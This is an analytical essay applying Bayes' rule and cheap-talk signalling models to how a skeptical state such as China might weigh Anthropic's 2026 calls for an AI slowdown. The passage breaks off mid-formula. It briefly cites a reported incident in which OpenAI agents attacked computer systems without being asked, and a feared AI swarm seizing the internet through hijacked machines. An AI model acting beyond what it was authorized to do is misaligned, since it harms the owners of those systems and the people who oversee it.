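# Costly signals and Bayesian updating: how a skeptical state should weigh a powerful state's warnings about AI danger

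## Why a warning from an interested state is hard to weigh

A state that is ahead in a dangerous technology sometimes warns other states about the danger and asks them to hold back. The warning may be true, but it may also be convenient, since rivals who hold back do not catch up. Economists and scholars of international relations study such messages as signals, meaning statements or actions from which one party tries to infer what another knows. The difficulty of judging such warnings is familiar from arms control and intelligence work, and artificial intelligence has provided a current example since the autumn of 2026.

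In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, warned that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He asked the industry to slow down and wanted democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He also wrote that the United States could take part in a coordinated slowdown without losing its lead, and, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering" and the state-run newspaper Global Times of a "Cold War playbook".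 A few days later Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, made the objection most plainly, writing that Amodei had geared his plea toward safeguarding the American lead.

The example is imperfect because a company issued the warning and its own government contradicted it. ABC News reported that the day after the essay came out, President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government in Beijing therefore has to interpret conflicting messages from within a leading power.

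### Bayes' rule and the weight of a warning

The *sender* is the state, agency or company that issues the warning, and the *receiver* is the state that must decide how much to believe it. An *interested sender* gains if the receiver believes the warning, whether or not it is true. Anthropic is an interested sender even if it warns in good faith, because it would face weaker competition if Chinese laboratories slowed down, whether or not runaway AI is a real danger.

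Before the warning arrives, the receiver holds some probability that the danger is real. This is its *prior*. The probability it holds afterwards is its *posterior*. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes the step from one to the other. Write D for "the danger is real" and W for "the sender warns". Then

P(D given W) = P(W given D) × P(D) / P(W),

and the same equation holds with "not D" in place of D. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(W), the overall probability of a warning, which would be awkward to estimate. What remains is the rule in odds form:

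**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the warning if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger is not real. Suppose a receiver has a prior of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the warning has a likelihood ratio of 5. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives posterior odds of 5 to 9, which is a probability of 5/14, or about 36%.

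Most of the difficulty with an interested sender comes from the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that it would warn even if the danger were not real. A sender that warns 90% of the time when the danger is real and 18% of the time when it is not has a ratio of 5. If the sender profits from alarm and would warn 60% of the time without any danger, the ratio falls to 1.5, and a receiver that starts at 10% moves to only about 14%. If the sender would warn in either case, the ratio is 1 and the receiver's estimate stays the same, even if it doesn't think the sender is lying.

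The prior matters as much as the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 5, a receiver that starts at 1% ends just below 5%, while one that starts at 50% ends at 83%, even though both have read the warning correctly. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) portrays Beijing as thinking that the answer to a rogue system might simply be to pull the plug and impose an internet blackout. A government that thinks this way starts with a low prior on loss of control in particular, so it may remain unconvinced without having misjudged Amodei.

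The receiver also has to say exactly what D is. Nearly every government would accept that advanced AI is dangerous. Amodei had a far more specific worry, that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. A warning can have a respectable likelihood ratio for the general claim but be much weaker evidence for the specific one, and a receiver that confuses the two claims will misstate its posterior.

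### Sincerity, accuracy and remedy

Even with D fixed, a warning that comes with a request combines questions of sincerity (does the sender believe what it says?), accuracy (is the belief correct?) and remedy (is the requested action the right response?). A signal can settle any one of these without settling the others.

Suppose the receiver could see the sender's deliberations and found it completely sincere. The receiver would then know only what the sender had concluded. If the sender's methods would find a danger in 80% of cases where one exists and 40% of cases where none does, the conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a receiver that had put the probability of danger at 10% should raise it to about 18%. Proof of sincerity cannot justify a larger increase, because it doesn't make the sender's methods more reliable. The same limit applies to a costly signal (an action too burdensome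 for a sender that did not believe its own warning) insofar as the action proves only belief.

The American case for invading Iraq in 2003 shows that whether a warning is sincere is a separate question from whether it is accurate. Virtually none of the administration's claims held up, but accounts differ on whether its leaders believed them. *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter published by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a large academic literature that attributes such failures to misperception. On that account, the United States invaded because its leaders sincerely overestimated Iraq's arsenal. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, rejects this explanation for the top officials, arguing that they knew what policy they wanted and picked the intelligence that would promote it.

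A warning can also be accurate without being sincere. An opportunist, meaning a sender that warns whenever doing so benefits it, will sometimes be right. Part of Amodei's case rested on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Investigators can determine whether the agents did so without forming any view of Amodei's motives.

Beijing and the American laboratories disagree most clearly about the remedy. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security listed six principal risks from AI on the same weekend that Amodei's essay appeared, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Later that month, Xi Jinping told his hosts in Washington that AI must remain under human control. Yet the two governments left the summit with a dialogue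 and a channel for reporting incidents, and according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), neither agreed to slow anything down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that regulation should aim at making systems trustworthy. The dangers these officials acknowledge only partly overlap with those Amodei describes, since a threat to the regime is different from a swarm that escapes its makers, and the overlap has not brought them any closer to his remedy.

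The proposed remedy combines measures that favor different parties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again combined coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls". ABC News quoted Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power. A state receiving the warning could reasonably refuse a bargain that kept it behind, even if it judged Amodei sincere and right about the danger. It could also accept one measure, such as the channel for incidents, while doubting nearly everything else he said.

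### What bias does to a claim

An interested motive doesn't make a warning false, though a skeptical receiver will be tempted to dismiss the warning on that ground. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation in Global Times, concluded that there was an "ulterior motive", the wish to keep market dominance. That may be right, but it doesn't show whether AI can escape control. Inferring that a claim is false from where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what made him so. The newspaper's reporters accepted that legitimate safety concerns exist, so their charge was one of insincerity. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, published in the same paper, Chen (2026) asked whether crowning a winner in the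 AI race would make the shared risks any less real, and answered that it clearly would not.

The source of a claim matters when the receiver cannot examine the grounds for it directly, a point the textbook fallacy can obscure. A valid proof is valid whoever wrote it, but when the receiver has only the sender's word, the sender's habits and incentives are most of the evidence. Bias makes a warning more probable when there is no danger, which raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

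Greater eagerness to warn can lower the ratio to 1, where the warning is worthless as evidence, but no further. For the warning to count against the danger, the sender would have to be more likely to warn when there was nothing to fear than when there was. This could happen if, for example, a company that found its product to be uncontrollable would hide the fact from customers and regulators, but would talk loudly about danger while it was still remote. A receiver that wants to treat a warning as reassurance has to argue that the sender behaves in some such way, and the fact that the sender profits from warning is not enough to establish this.

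Interests can also lead a speaker either to exaggerate a danger or to play it down. Amodei mentions that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit the firms they govern. Both accusations imply that the company has a reason to exaggerate. But Anthropic also sells AI systems, and fear of AI hurts some of its business. A president who wants his country to win the AI race has a reason to call the danger small, so a receiver that discounts Amodei's warning because of his interest should also discount Trump's reassurance.

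### Threat inflation

Scholars of international relations have a term for the abuse that the receiver fears. Thrall and Cramer, the editors of a volume on American foreign policy after the invasion of Iraq, define *threat inflation* as an effort by elites to create concern for a threat beyond the scope and urgency "that disinterested analysis would justify". Kaufmann offers four marks, any one of which is enough:

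- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, given the ambiguity of the evidence;
- a consistent pattern of worst-case assertions on factual questions that have little to do with one another;
- a double standard in judging intelligence, which favors the worst case;
- circular reasoning.

He finds all four in the Iraq campaign. Officials said Saddam Hussein could not be deterred, although few experts doubted that the United States had deterred him since 1991. They claimed at the same time that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, was close to a nuclear weapon and held chemical and biological arms. They publicized favorable analyses and suppressed contrary ones. They treated his hostile intentions as evidence of the weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

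Honest errors on unrelated questions should fall in different directions, so a state that reaches the most alarming answer every time is probably choosing its answers. A state that releases only its alarming reports will have some to release whether or not the danger is real, which brings the likelihood ratio of any one report closer to 1. Circular reasoning counts the same evidence twice, multiplying the odds by its likelihood ratio each time.

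A state can mislead without lying. Kaufmann quotes an unnamed official who told ABC News, about Iraq's weapons, "We were not lying"; it was "just a matter of emphasis". *Alarums and Excursions* gives the example of someone who warns a beginner on the gentle ski slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches, citing skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Everything the speaker says is true, but the warning leaves out how likely an avalanche is on those slopes.

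Both definitions measure a warning against what disinterested analysts would say, but the receiver may have no such analysts to ask. *Alarums and Excursions* notes that information about security threats is expensive, that it comes mostly from governments and analysts tied to them, and that prudent warning and inflation are hard to tell apart when it is the speaker's job to warn. This weakness in the concept matters a good deal for AI, because the companies that build frontier systems hold much of the relevant knowledge. The receiver can still check the sender's public statements for an unbroken run of worst cases or a circular argument, but it cannot so easily tell whether a claim exceeds the plausible range.

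This literature mostly concerns leaders who frighten their own public, and Kaufmann attributes much of the success of the campaign for the Iraq war to a president's authority at home. A rival government does not grant the sender that authority, so it is less likely to believe an inflated threat but also more likely to dismiss a real one.

### Belief and decision

The receiver of a warning can err by believing a false alarm or by dismissing a true one. Most of the American public believed a false alarm over Iraq, and Kaufmann lists the resulting harms as the fighting after the invasion, damage to America's reputation abroad and wider support for Islamist views. *Alarums and Excursions* cites the usual examples of danger that governments failed to see in time, the rise of Nazi Germany and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

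These errors rarely cost the same, and the difference should affect what the receiver does. Let C be the loss from holding back when there is no danger, and L the loss from carrying on when there is one, compared with what holding back would have saved. With a probability p that the danger is real, holding back is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is to say when

p > C / (C + L).

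If L is four times C, the threshold is 20%, so the receiver that gave the warning a ratio of 5 and reached 36% should hold back, while the one that discounted the warning for the sender's interest and reached 14% should carry on. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50% and both should carry on. If L is nineteen times C, the threshold is 5%, and a receiver with a prior of 10% should have held back even before the warning. When one state's restraint would avert little of the harm because others carry on regardless, L is small and the threshold is high.

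C and L should not affect p. Neither appears in the likelihood ratio, which depends only on how probable the warning is in each case. A receiver that raises its probability because the catastrophe would be terrible counts the catastrophe twice, once in its belief and once in its threshold. Lowering the probability because restraint would be burdensome is the same kind of mistake. In February 2003 Colin Powell, then secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that the United States "will not and cannot run" the risk that Hussein would someday use his weapons. Hussein turned out not to have the weapons, and Powell's statement, though at least arguable as a claim about L, had given his listeners no reason to raise p.

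The receiver's costs can, however, be the sender's gains. If restraint would set China back by several years, that is a cost to China and also a motive for an American sender to recommend restraint. The size of C then does bear on belief, but only as evidence of how readily the sender would have warned without cause. Once the receiver has included that in the denominator, it should not discount the warning for it again.

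## What a bare statement can tell the receiver

To estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the receiver has to decide what kind of sender it may be facing. This is hardest when the warning is a bare statement, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by issuing it and provides nothing the receiver can check. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* and have worked out in some detail how much they can convey when the sender has an interest in the outcome.

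### Honest senders and opportunists

Suppose the receiver thinks the sender is honest with probability q and an opportunist with probability 1 − q. An honest sender bases its warnings on what it finds. Its methods are good but imperfect, so it warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it is not. An opportunist warns with probability 0.9 in either case.

If the danger is real, both kinds of sender warn with probability 0.9, whatever q is. If there is no danger, the probability of a warning is

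P(W given not D) = 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q,

and the likelihood ratio is therefore

0.9 / (0.9 − 0.8q).

When the receiver gives even odds on the sender's honesty (q = 0.5), the denominator is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.8. That raises a prior of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 17% (odds of 1 to 5).

| Probability that the sender is honest (q) | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Posterior from a 10% prior |
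|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 50% |

The ratio rises slowly at first and steeply as q approaches 1, so even a small doubt about a mostly trusted sender lowers it a lot. A one-in-ten chance that the sender is an opportunist cuts the ratio from 9 to 5. Opportunists give false warnings nine times as often as honest senders do, so at q = 0.9 they account for half of the warnings the receiver would hear if there were no danger.

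Silence is informative too. At q = 0.5, the sender stays silent with probability 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.2, which lowers the receiver's probability of danger from 10% to about 2%. The receiver should update more on this sender's silence, which divides the odds of danger by five, than on its warning, which multiplies them by less than two.

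The model holds q fixed, though it can change as the receiver gains experience with the sender. The model is also crude because the sender either warns or does not. Real warnings come in degrees, and a real sender's interest may lead it to distort the truth only somewhat.

### Crawford and Sobel's model

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) is the standard treatment of partial conflict. The sender knows a number t, which can stand here for the severity of the danger, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). The receiver knows only that every value in this range is equally likely. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a, such as a degree of restraint, on the same scale. In the version that Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) set out in a survey with the same title, the receiver loses (t − a)², so it wants restraint to match the danger exactly.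 The sender loses (t + b − a)², so it wants restraint to exceed the danger by b. Both sides know the size of this bias.

With any bias at all, exact reports cannot be credible. Suppose the bias b is 0.1. If the receiver took reports at face value, a sender that had found 0.4 would report 0.5. A receiver that expected this would subtract 0.1, the sender would then add 0.2, and so on. A pattern of behavior can last only if it is an *equilibrium*, in which neither side would do better by changing only its own behavior. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their game, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals t lies in.

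Take the case of two intervals, with a cut point x between them. A receiver that hears "below x" knows that t lies somewhere between 0 and x, and its best action is the midpoint, x/2. On hearing "above x" its best action is (1 + x)/2. A sender whose finding is exactly x has to be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise senders just to one side of x would switch. That sender's ideal action, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two actions on offer:

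x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = x/2 + 1/4,

which gives

x = 1/2 − 2b.

For b = 0.1 the cut point is 0.3. The receiver responds to the message "below 0.3" with restraint of 0.15 and to "above 0.3" with restraint of 0.65. A sender that has found a danger of 0.25 would like restraint of 0.35. If it says "below 0.3", restraint is 0.20 too low, and if it says "above 0.3", restraint is 0.30 too high. It would prefer to exaggerate a little, but the only exaggeration available is a large one, so it reports truthfully.

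This stops working once b reaches 1/4, because the cut point falls to 0 and no findings are left for the lower message. A sender that has found no danger now wants restraint of 0.25, which is as close to 0.5 (what an uninformed receiver would choose) as it is to 0. With any larger bias, it strictly prefers 0.5. Every sender would then raise the alarm, and the receiver would learn nothing. Economists call this *pooling*, meaning that senders with different findings behave alike, as opposed to a *separating* equilibrium, where they behave differently and the receiver can tell them apart. Smaller biases allow finer reports. The same indifference condition makes each interval 4b wider than the one below it, so a sender with b = 0.05 can use three messages, with cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47.

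Because the intervals widen as the danger rises, reassurance from an alarm-prone sender is more precise than its alarm. The receiver knows the danger to within 0.15 either way after hearing "below 0.3", but only to within 0.35 after hearing "above 0.3". The sender reassures only when its finding is so low that an alarm would produce more restraint than even the sender wants. It sends the upper message for every other finding, from mild concern to catastrophe.

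Strong language is therefore poor evidence of a strong finding. The equilibrium determines which findings share a message but leaves the wording open, and Blume and colleagues note that all the senders in the top interval might declare that the state is 1, the maximum. A receiver that knew the bias would read "catastrophic" as "somewhere above 0.3, on average 0.65".

Even so, the two messages cut the receiver's average squared error by nearly two thirds, from 1/12 (about 0.083) to about 0.031. The sender's own average loss is the receiver's plus b², so its lack of credibility hurts it as much as it hurts the receiver, and a sender that is truly worried would like to convey more than its interest lets it say credibly.

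Between states, how much a bare statement can convey depends on the size of the sender's bias, b. If American officials would like China to halt its most advanced AI work however small the danger, their bias is well above 1/4 and their bare statements convey nothing. If they want only somewhat more caution than Beijing would choose with the same information, they can still convey a coarse message. Beijing does not know which of these is true. The honest-or-opportunist model is a rough way to handle that uncertainty, with the opportunist representing a sender whose bias is too large for communication.

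The two sides may also fail to reach the informative equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to choose its words carefully. Crawford and Sobel argued that players would settle on the most informative equilibrium, since both sides prefer it before the sender learns t. Two governments that have long disregarded each other's statements might not do so.

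### Advice against the adviser's leaning

If a biased source is informative mainly when it speaks against its bias, a decision maker might benefit from consulting one. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) showed that this can be rational even when biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice and has no value in itself.

For example, suppose a skeptical receiver puts the probability of danger at 10% and will hold back only if it exceeds 50%. A neutral adviser warns 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% if it is not. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the receiver's probability to 31%. The receiver carries on whatever this adviser says, so the advice is useless to it. A complacent adviser warns 50% of the time if the danger is real and only 2% if it is not. This adviser misses half of all real dangers, but its warning has a likelihood ratio of 25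 and raises the receiver's probability to 74%, so the receiver holds back.

In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. Myers argued that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation alerts a leader to the harm a proposal could do in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

A government that doubts AI is dangerous would learn the most from warnings by people who usually dismiss the danger. If President Trump or Gao Wen had issued Amodei's warning, Beijing would have had much more reason to revise its estimate of the risk.

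The receiver must identify the sender's leaning on the particular question. A company that often raises alarms about AI in general may still tend to reassure people about the model it is about to sell, in which case its statement that the model is safe serves its interest. The receiver must also check that a seemingly surprising statement really does go against the sender's leaning. An adviser known for complacency who has quietly changed employers, or who wants something new, no longer has the 2% false-alarm rate that made his warning so strong.

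### One warning before several audiences

The discussion so far has assumed a single receiver. A public warning about AI also reaches investors and the sender's own regulators, and the sender cares how they react. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked how a second audience changes what a speaker can credibly tell the first.

In their model there are two possible states of the world, and each audience has one action that is right for it in each state. The sender's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two audiences. Its payoff from an audience that learns the truth depends on the audience and the state, and its payoff from an audience that is misled is zero. The sender can be honest with one audience in private only if its payoff from that audience learning the truth is positive in both states. It can be honest in public if its total payoff from both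 audiences learning the truth is zero or more in both states.

An AI company with a foreign rival and domestic investors might have payoffs like these, which are invented for illustration:

| Audience | Danger real, audience learns it | No danger, audience learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state | +3 | −2 |
| Investors | −2 | +3 |
| Both at once | +1 | +1 |

If the company spoke only to the rival, it would always claim that there was danger, because it loses when the rival correctly concludes that there is none. If it spoke only to its investors, it would always say that all was well. Neither audience could therefore believe what it heard in private. In public, however, the company gains 1 from the truth in either state, so both audiences can believe its statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands,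 and so has reason to tell the rating agency that its finances are strong and the union that they are weak.

The result depends on investors disliking the danger. If they take "our technology may escape control" to mean "our technology is immensely powerful" and buy more shares, the signs in their row are reversed and the discipline disappears. Because the payoffs add up, regulators can be included as a third row. If a credible danger would bring rules costly to the company, with payoffs of −2 and +2, the totals become −1 and +3, and the company would now rather deny a real danger. If the rules would instead mainly burden its smaller competitors, with payoffs of +2 and −2, the totals become +3 and −1, and the company would warn whether or not there was any danger. A rival government therefore needs to know how a warning affects the sender at home before it can judge how much weight to give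 it.

A sender can also weaken the discipline of addressing several audiences at once by giving each a different message. Amodei's assurance that the United States could join a slowdown without losing its lead made his warning less costly at home, so audiences abroad could learn less from it.

Publicity can also do harm. If a speaker could be honest with one listener in private, adding a second listener to whom it wants to lie may prevent that honest exchange. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest that if all statements at summit meetings were public, the incentive to play to the public might leave only "vacuous posturing".

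In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010), Battaglini and Makarov tested these predictions on 48 Princeton students, who played first in pairs and then in groups with two receivers. They made ten comparisons between the private and public versions of a game. The senders' behavior fitted the theory in all ten, and the receivers' in eight. Receivers tended to focus on their own relationship with the sender and partly overlook the other receiver, though less so with experience. A foreign ministry reading an American company's warning could easily make the same mistake.

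### When diplomatic words carry weight

Many scholars of international relations have doubted that adversaries can tell each other anything by words alone. *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2008) summarizes the usual argument, which goes back to the political scientist James Fearon. A state that appears more willing to fight gets a better settlement, so every state has reason to claim it is willing, and the claim conveys nothing.

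*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives a counterexample from autumn 1876. Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. Bismarck's government had moved no troops and made no public commitment. Yet from then on Russia took German support for Austria into account, and a Russian diplomat recorded that his government abandoned the idea of declaring war.

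Trager's explanation is that a threatened state can look for new allies, build up its arms or strike first, as well as give in or refuse. Germany therefore risked making Russia an enemy across their whole relationship by making even a veiled threat. Russia could infer that Germany cared about Austria, because a Germany that cared little would not have run that risk. Sending the message required no sacrifice in itself, but Germany had reason not to bluff because of how Russia would react if it believed the threat. Trager compares this to an applicant for an airline pilot's job, who has little reason to invent flying experience because he might then have to fly the plane.

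A bare statement can inform the receiver only if three conditions hold. First, the receiver must be willing to change its policy when its beliefs change. Second, the receiver's reaction must be unwelcome enough to deter an insincere sender, but a sincere sender must still find the message worth sending. Third, the two sides' interests must partly overlap, because in a purely zero-sum relationship the receiver should not act on anything the sender wants it to believe.

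Trager's model concerns threats, in which a state reveals its own intentions, whereas a warning about AI is a claim about the world. The model's logic applies to warnings only if an opportunist could be harmed by being believed, which is possible. A rival persuaded that AI is about to become powerful enough to escape its makers could conclude that AI is also powerful enough to decide a war, and spend more on it. The rival could also demand that the sender stop first. If such reactions are likely, an opportunist has a reason to keep quiet, so a warning carries more weight. If the rival's only likely reaction is to slow down, an opportunist risks nothing by sending a warning, and the likelihood ratio in the table still applies.

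The same reasoning makes silence weaker evidence that there is no danger. Trager finds that a resolved state will sometimes hide its resolve, even when revealing it would have prevented a war, because it does not want the other side to prepare. By analogy, a government that had found a real danger in its own AI systems might say nothing for fear of speeding up its rivals. In the honest-or-opportunist model, an honest sender stays silent about a real danger only one time in ten, a rate that may be too low for states.

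### What people do in the laboratory

The theory assumes that both sides reason carefully about each other's incentives. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang 2003, final version published 2006) reports an experiment at UCLA that tested how far people do this. A computer drew a number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent a message about it to the receiver. The receiver then picked a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, while senders earned most if the receiver's number was higher than the true one by a fixed amount d. The players, mostly undergraduates, were anonymous, and no two were paired more than once.

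The researchers varied d and measured two correlations. The correlation between the true number and the message shows how informative senders were, and the correlation between the message and the action shows how much receivers relied on the messages. The predictions are for the most informative equilibrium.

| Sender's bias (d) | Number and message: predicted | Number and message: observed | Message and action: predicted | Message and action: observed |
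|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

As Crawford and Sobel's theory implies, communication deteriorated as interests diverged. But whenever the bias was more than trivial, senders were more truthful and receivers more trusting than the theory predicts. At d = 4, messages carry no information in the only equilibrium, yet these messages plainly carried some.

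The results at d = 4 come closest to the position of a skeptical state. Senders chose the most alarming message, "9", in 332 of 580 rounds. They sent it 83% of the time when the true number was 9 and 51% of the time when it was anything else, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The reassuring message, "1", was again rarer but stronger evidence. Senders chose it only 31 times, but its likelihood ratio for a true number of 1 was above 6.

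Receivers judged the messages poorly. After a "9", the true number averaged 6.0, but receivers chose 6.6 on average. They earned an average of 65.8 points a round, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. A receiver that discounted the messages correctly would have earned more than 71.6, because the messages did contain usable information. Receivers did not clearly improve over 31 rounds.

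Blume and colleagues found the same pattern of excess truth and excess trust across the experiments with a single sender and receiver, except one that included a market for the information. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, reproduced it with Taiwanese subjects, although play came closer to the theory in a simpler version of the game with three states. One explanation is limited reasoning. Some senders tell the truth, others exaggerate because they assume receivers will believe them, and receivers differ in how many such steps they anticipate. Another is that people dislike lying. Blume and colleagues describe a model in which senders are more averse to larger lies. These senders inflate their claims by amounts that a sophisticated receiver can work out and subtract.

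Applying these numbers to governments would be rash. The subjects were strangers playing for modest sums, while a foreign ministry has analysts, records of past dealings and much more to lose from believing a false claim. An official drafting a government's warning may also feel less uncomfortable about exaggerating than a student does. But some governments, like some of the subjects, probably tell the truth even when it is against their interest, so a receiver that assumes every sender is purely opportunistic will ignore useful information.

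### How far to discount

To weigh a bare statement, the receiver should estimate how often this source would make that exact statement if it were false. This probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If a government mentions the dangers of AI in every speech, another mention has a ratio close to 1, because the government would have made it either way. If the same government says for the first time that a particular system is out of control, the probability that it would say so without cause may be much lower. Ten officials repeating one finding should count as one statement, since they would all have repeated it even if it were wrong.

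Receivers tend to ask whether the source gains from being believed, which is easier than estimating how often it would warn falsely. They still need that estimate even if the source does gain. A receiver should ignore the warning altogether only if the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. In the honest-or-opportunist model, that happens only when q is zero, meaning the source never speaks from what it has found. Few receivers can be certain of that about a foreign government with all its scientists and agencies.

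A receiver should believe the opposite of the warning only if the ratio is below 1. In the model the ratio is never below 1, because the denominator, 0.9 − 0.8q, is never larger than the numerator, 0.9. Cai and Wang's senders had a strong incentive to exaggerate, but when they sent a "9", the true number was higher than average. A receiver that took "9" as a sign of a low number would have lost money.

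## Track records and false alarms

The honest-or-opportunist model treated q, the probability that the sender is honest, as fixed. A receiver that has dealt with the sender before can improve its estimate of q by updating on the sender's past warnings and silences. The update follows Bayes' rule, and the likelihood ratio is the probability of that behavior from an honest sender divided by its probability from an opportunist.

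Suppose a receiver starts at q = 0.5 and later learns that there was no danger in an earlier case. An honest sender would have warned in that case with probability 0.1, and an opportunist with probability 0.9. If the sender warned, the odds that it is honest fall from 1:1 to 1:9, and q drops to 0.1. If the sender stayed silent, the probabilities are reversed and q rises to 0.9.

| What the receiver learns about the last episode | q afterwards | Likelihood ratio of the next warning | Posterior from a 10% prior |
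|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, no danger | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Warning, real danger | 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% |
| Silence, real danger | 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% |
| Silence, no danger | 0.9 | 5.0 | 36% |

A warning that comes true leaves q unchanged, since an opportunist would have issued it too. A government's warnings carry weight if it has a record of staying quiet when an alarm would have served its interests. Silence at other times doesn't count, because an opportunist would also have kept quiet.

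### Honesty on small matters

The table assumes that an opportunist raises an alarm whenever it would be profitable, but a patient one would wait. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modeled an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. In his models, people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting that credibility. Salonen and Wiberg (1987) applied the idea to politics in *Reputation Pays*, where an enemy has reason to behave like a friend to have better opportunities later. According to a summary by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), trust-building typically comes early in the equilibria of such models, followed by exploitation that destroys the trust.

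An opportunistic sender tells the truth while the stakes are low and lies when they are high. This is because a sender whose lie is believed gains in proportion to what is at stake now, but loses whatever its credibility would have brought later.

Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, worked out how fast the stakes must grow to keep a biased party on its best behavior. In their model the party with the hidden bias is the one who receives advice, but the trade-off is the same. Suppose there are two decisions, with stakes s₁ and s₂, and the biased party would like each action to differ by b from the one its adviser prefers. Behaving well on the first decision costs it s₁b². Misbehaving costs nothing at once, but the adviser then stops sharing information, and having to guess on the second decision costs s₂/4. The two costs are equal when

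s₂ = 4b² × s₁.

With b = 1, the second decision must matter four times as much as the first. With more than two decisions, the stakes must grow by the same factor at each step. The last decision therefore has the highest stakes, and a biased party will follow its bias there even if it has behaved well until then, because no later decisions depend on its reputation.

For a receiver of AI warnings, this makes honesty about minor matters weak evidence of honesty about the largest one. Suppose half of all opportunists are patient and behave like honest senders until the stakes are high. A correct silence on a small matter then raises q from 0.5 to 0.64 instead of 0.9. Further correct silences make it less likely that the sender is an impatient opportunist, but they cannot distinguish patient ones from honest senders, so q cannot rise above two thirds however long the record grows. At that ceiling,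 a warning about the largest matter has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. A false alarm on a small matter still counts against the sender, because it suggests the sender will mislead even when little is at stake.

Opportunists also benefit from the errors of honest senders. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose private information is noisy. The noise keeps the public from learning whether an announcement was honest, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". The table partly allows for this, because a false alarm lowers q to 0.1 and not to zero. If honest senders gave false alarms 30% of the time, one such alarm would lower q only to 0.25. Methods for testing AI systems for dangerous behavior are new, so an opportunist can plausibly blame a false alarm on its tests.

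### Why a state might protect its word

Anne Sartori, however, argues in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) that states have good reason to stay honest, because they will need others to believe them again. In her account, a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in its next dispute, so it will often concede a less important issue honestly to save its credibility for one it cares about more. In *Honest Threats* (2002), Guisinger and Smith likewise attribute credibility to the future gains that an honest record brings, whereas older theories attributed it to a reputation for resolve or strength.

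The two arguments concern the same inequality. Let G be the gain from one false warning that the receiver believes, V the value of being believed in each later year, and δ the weight the sender gives to next year relative to this one. If a single exposed lie ends the sender's credibility for good, honesty pays as long as

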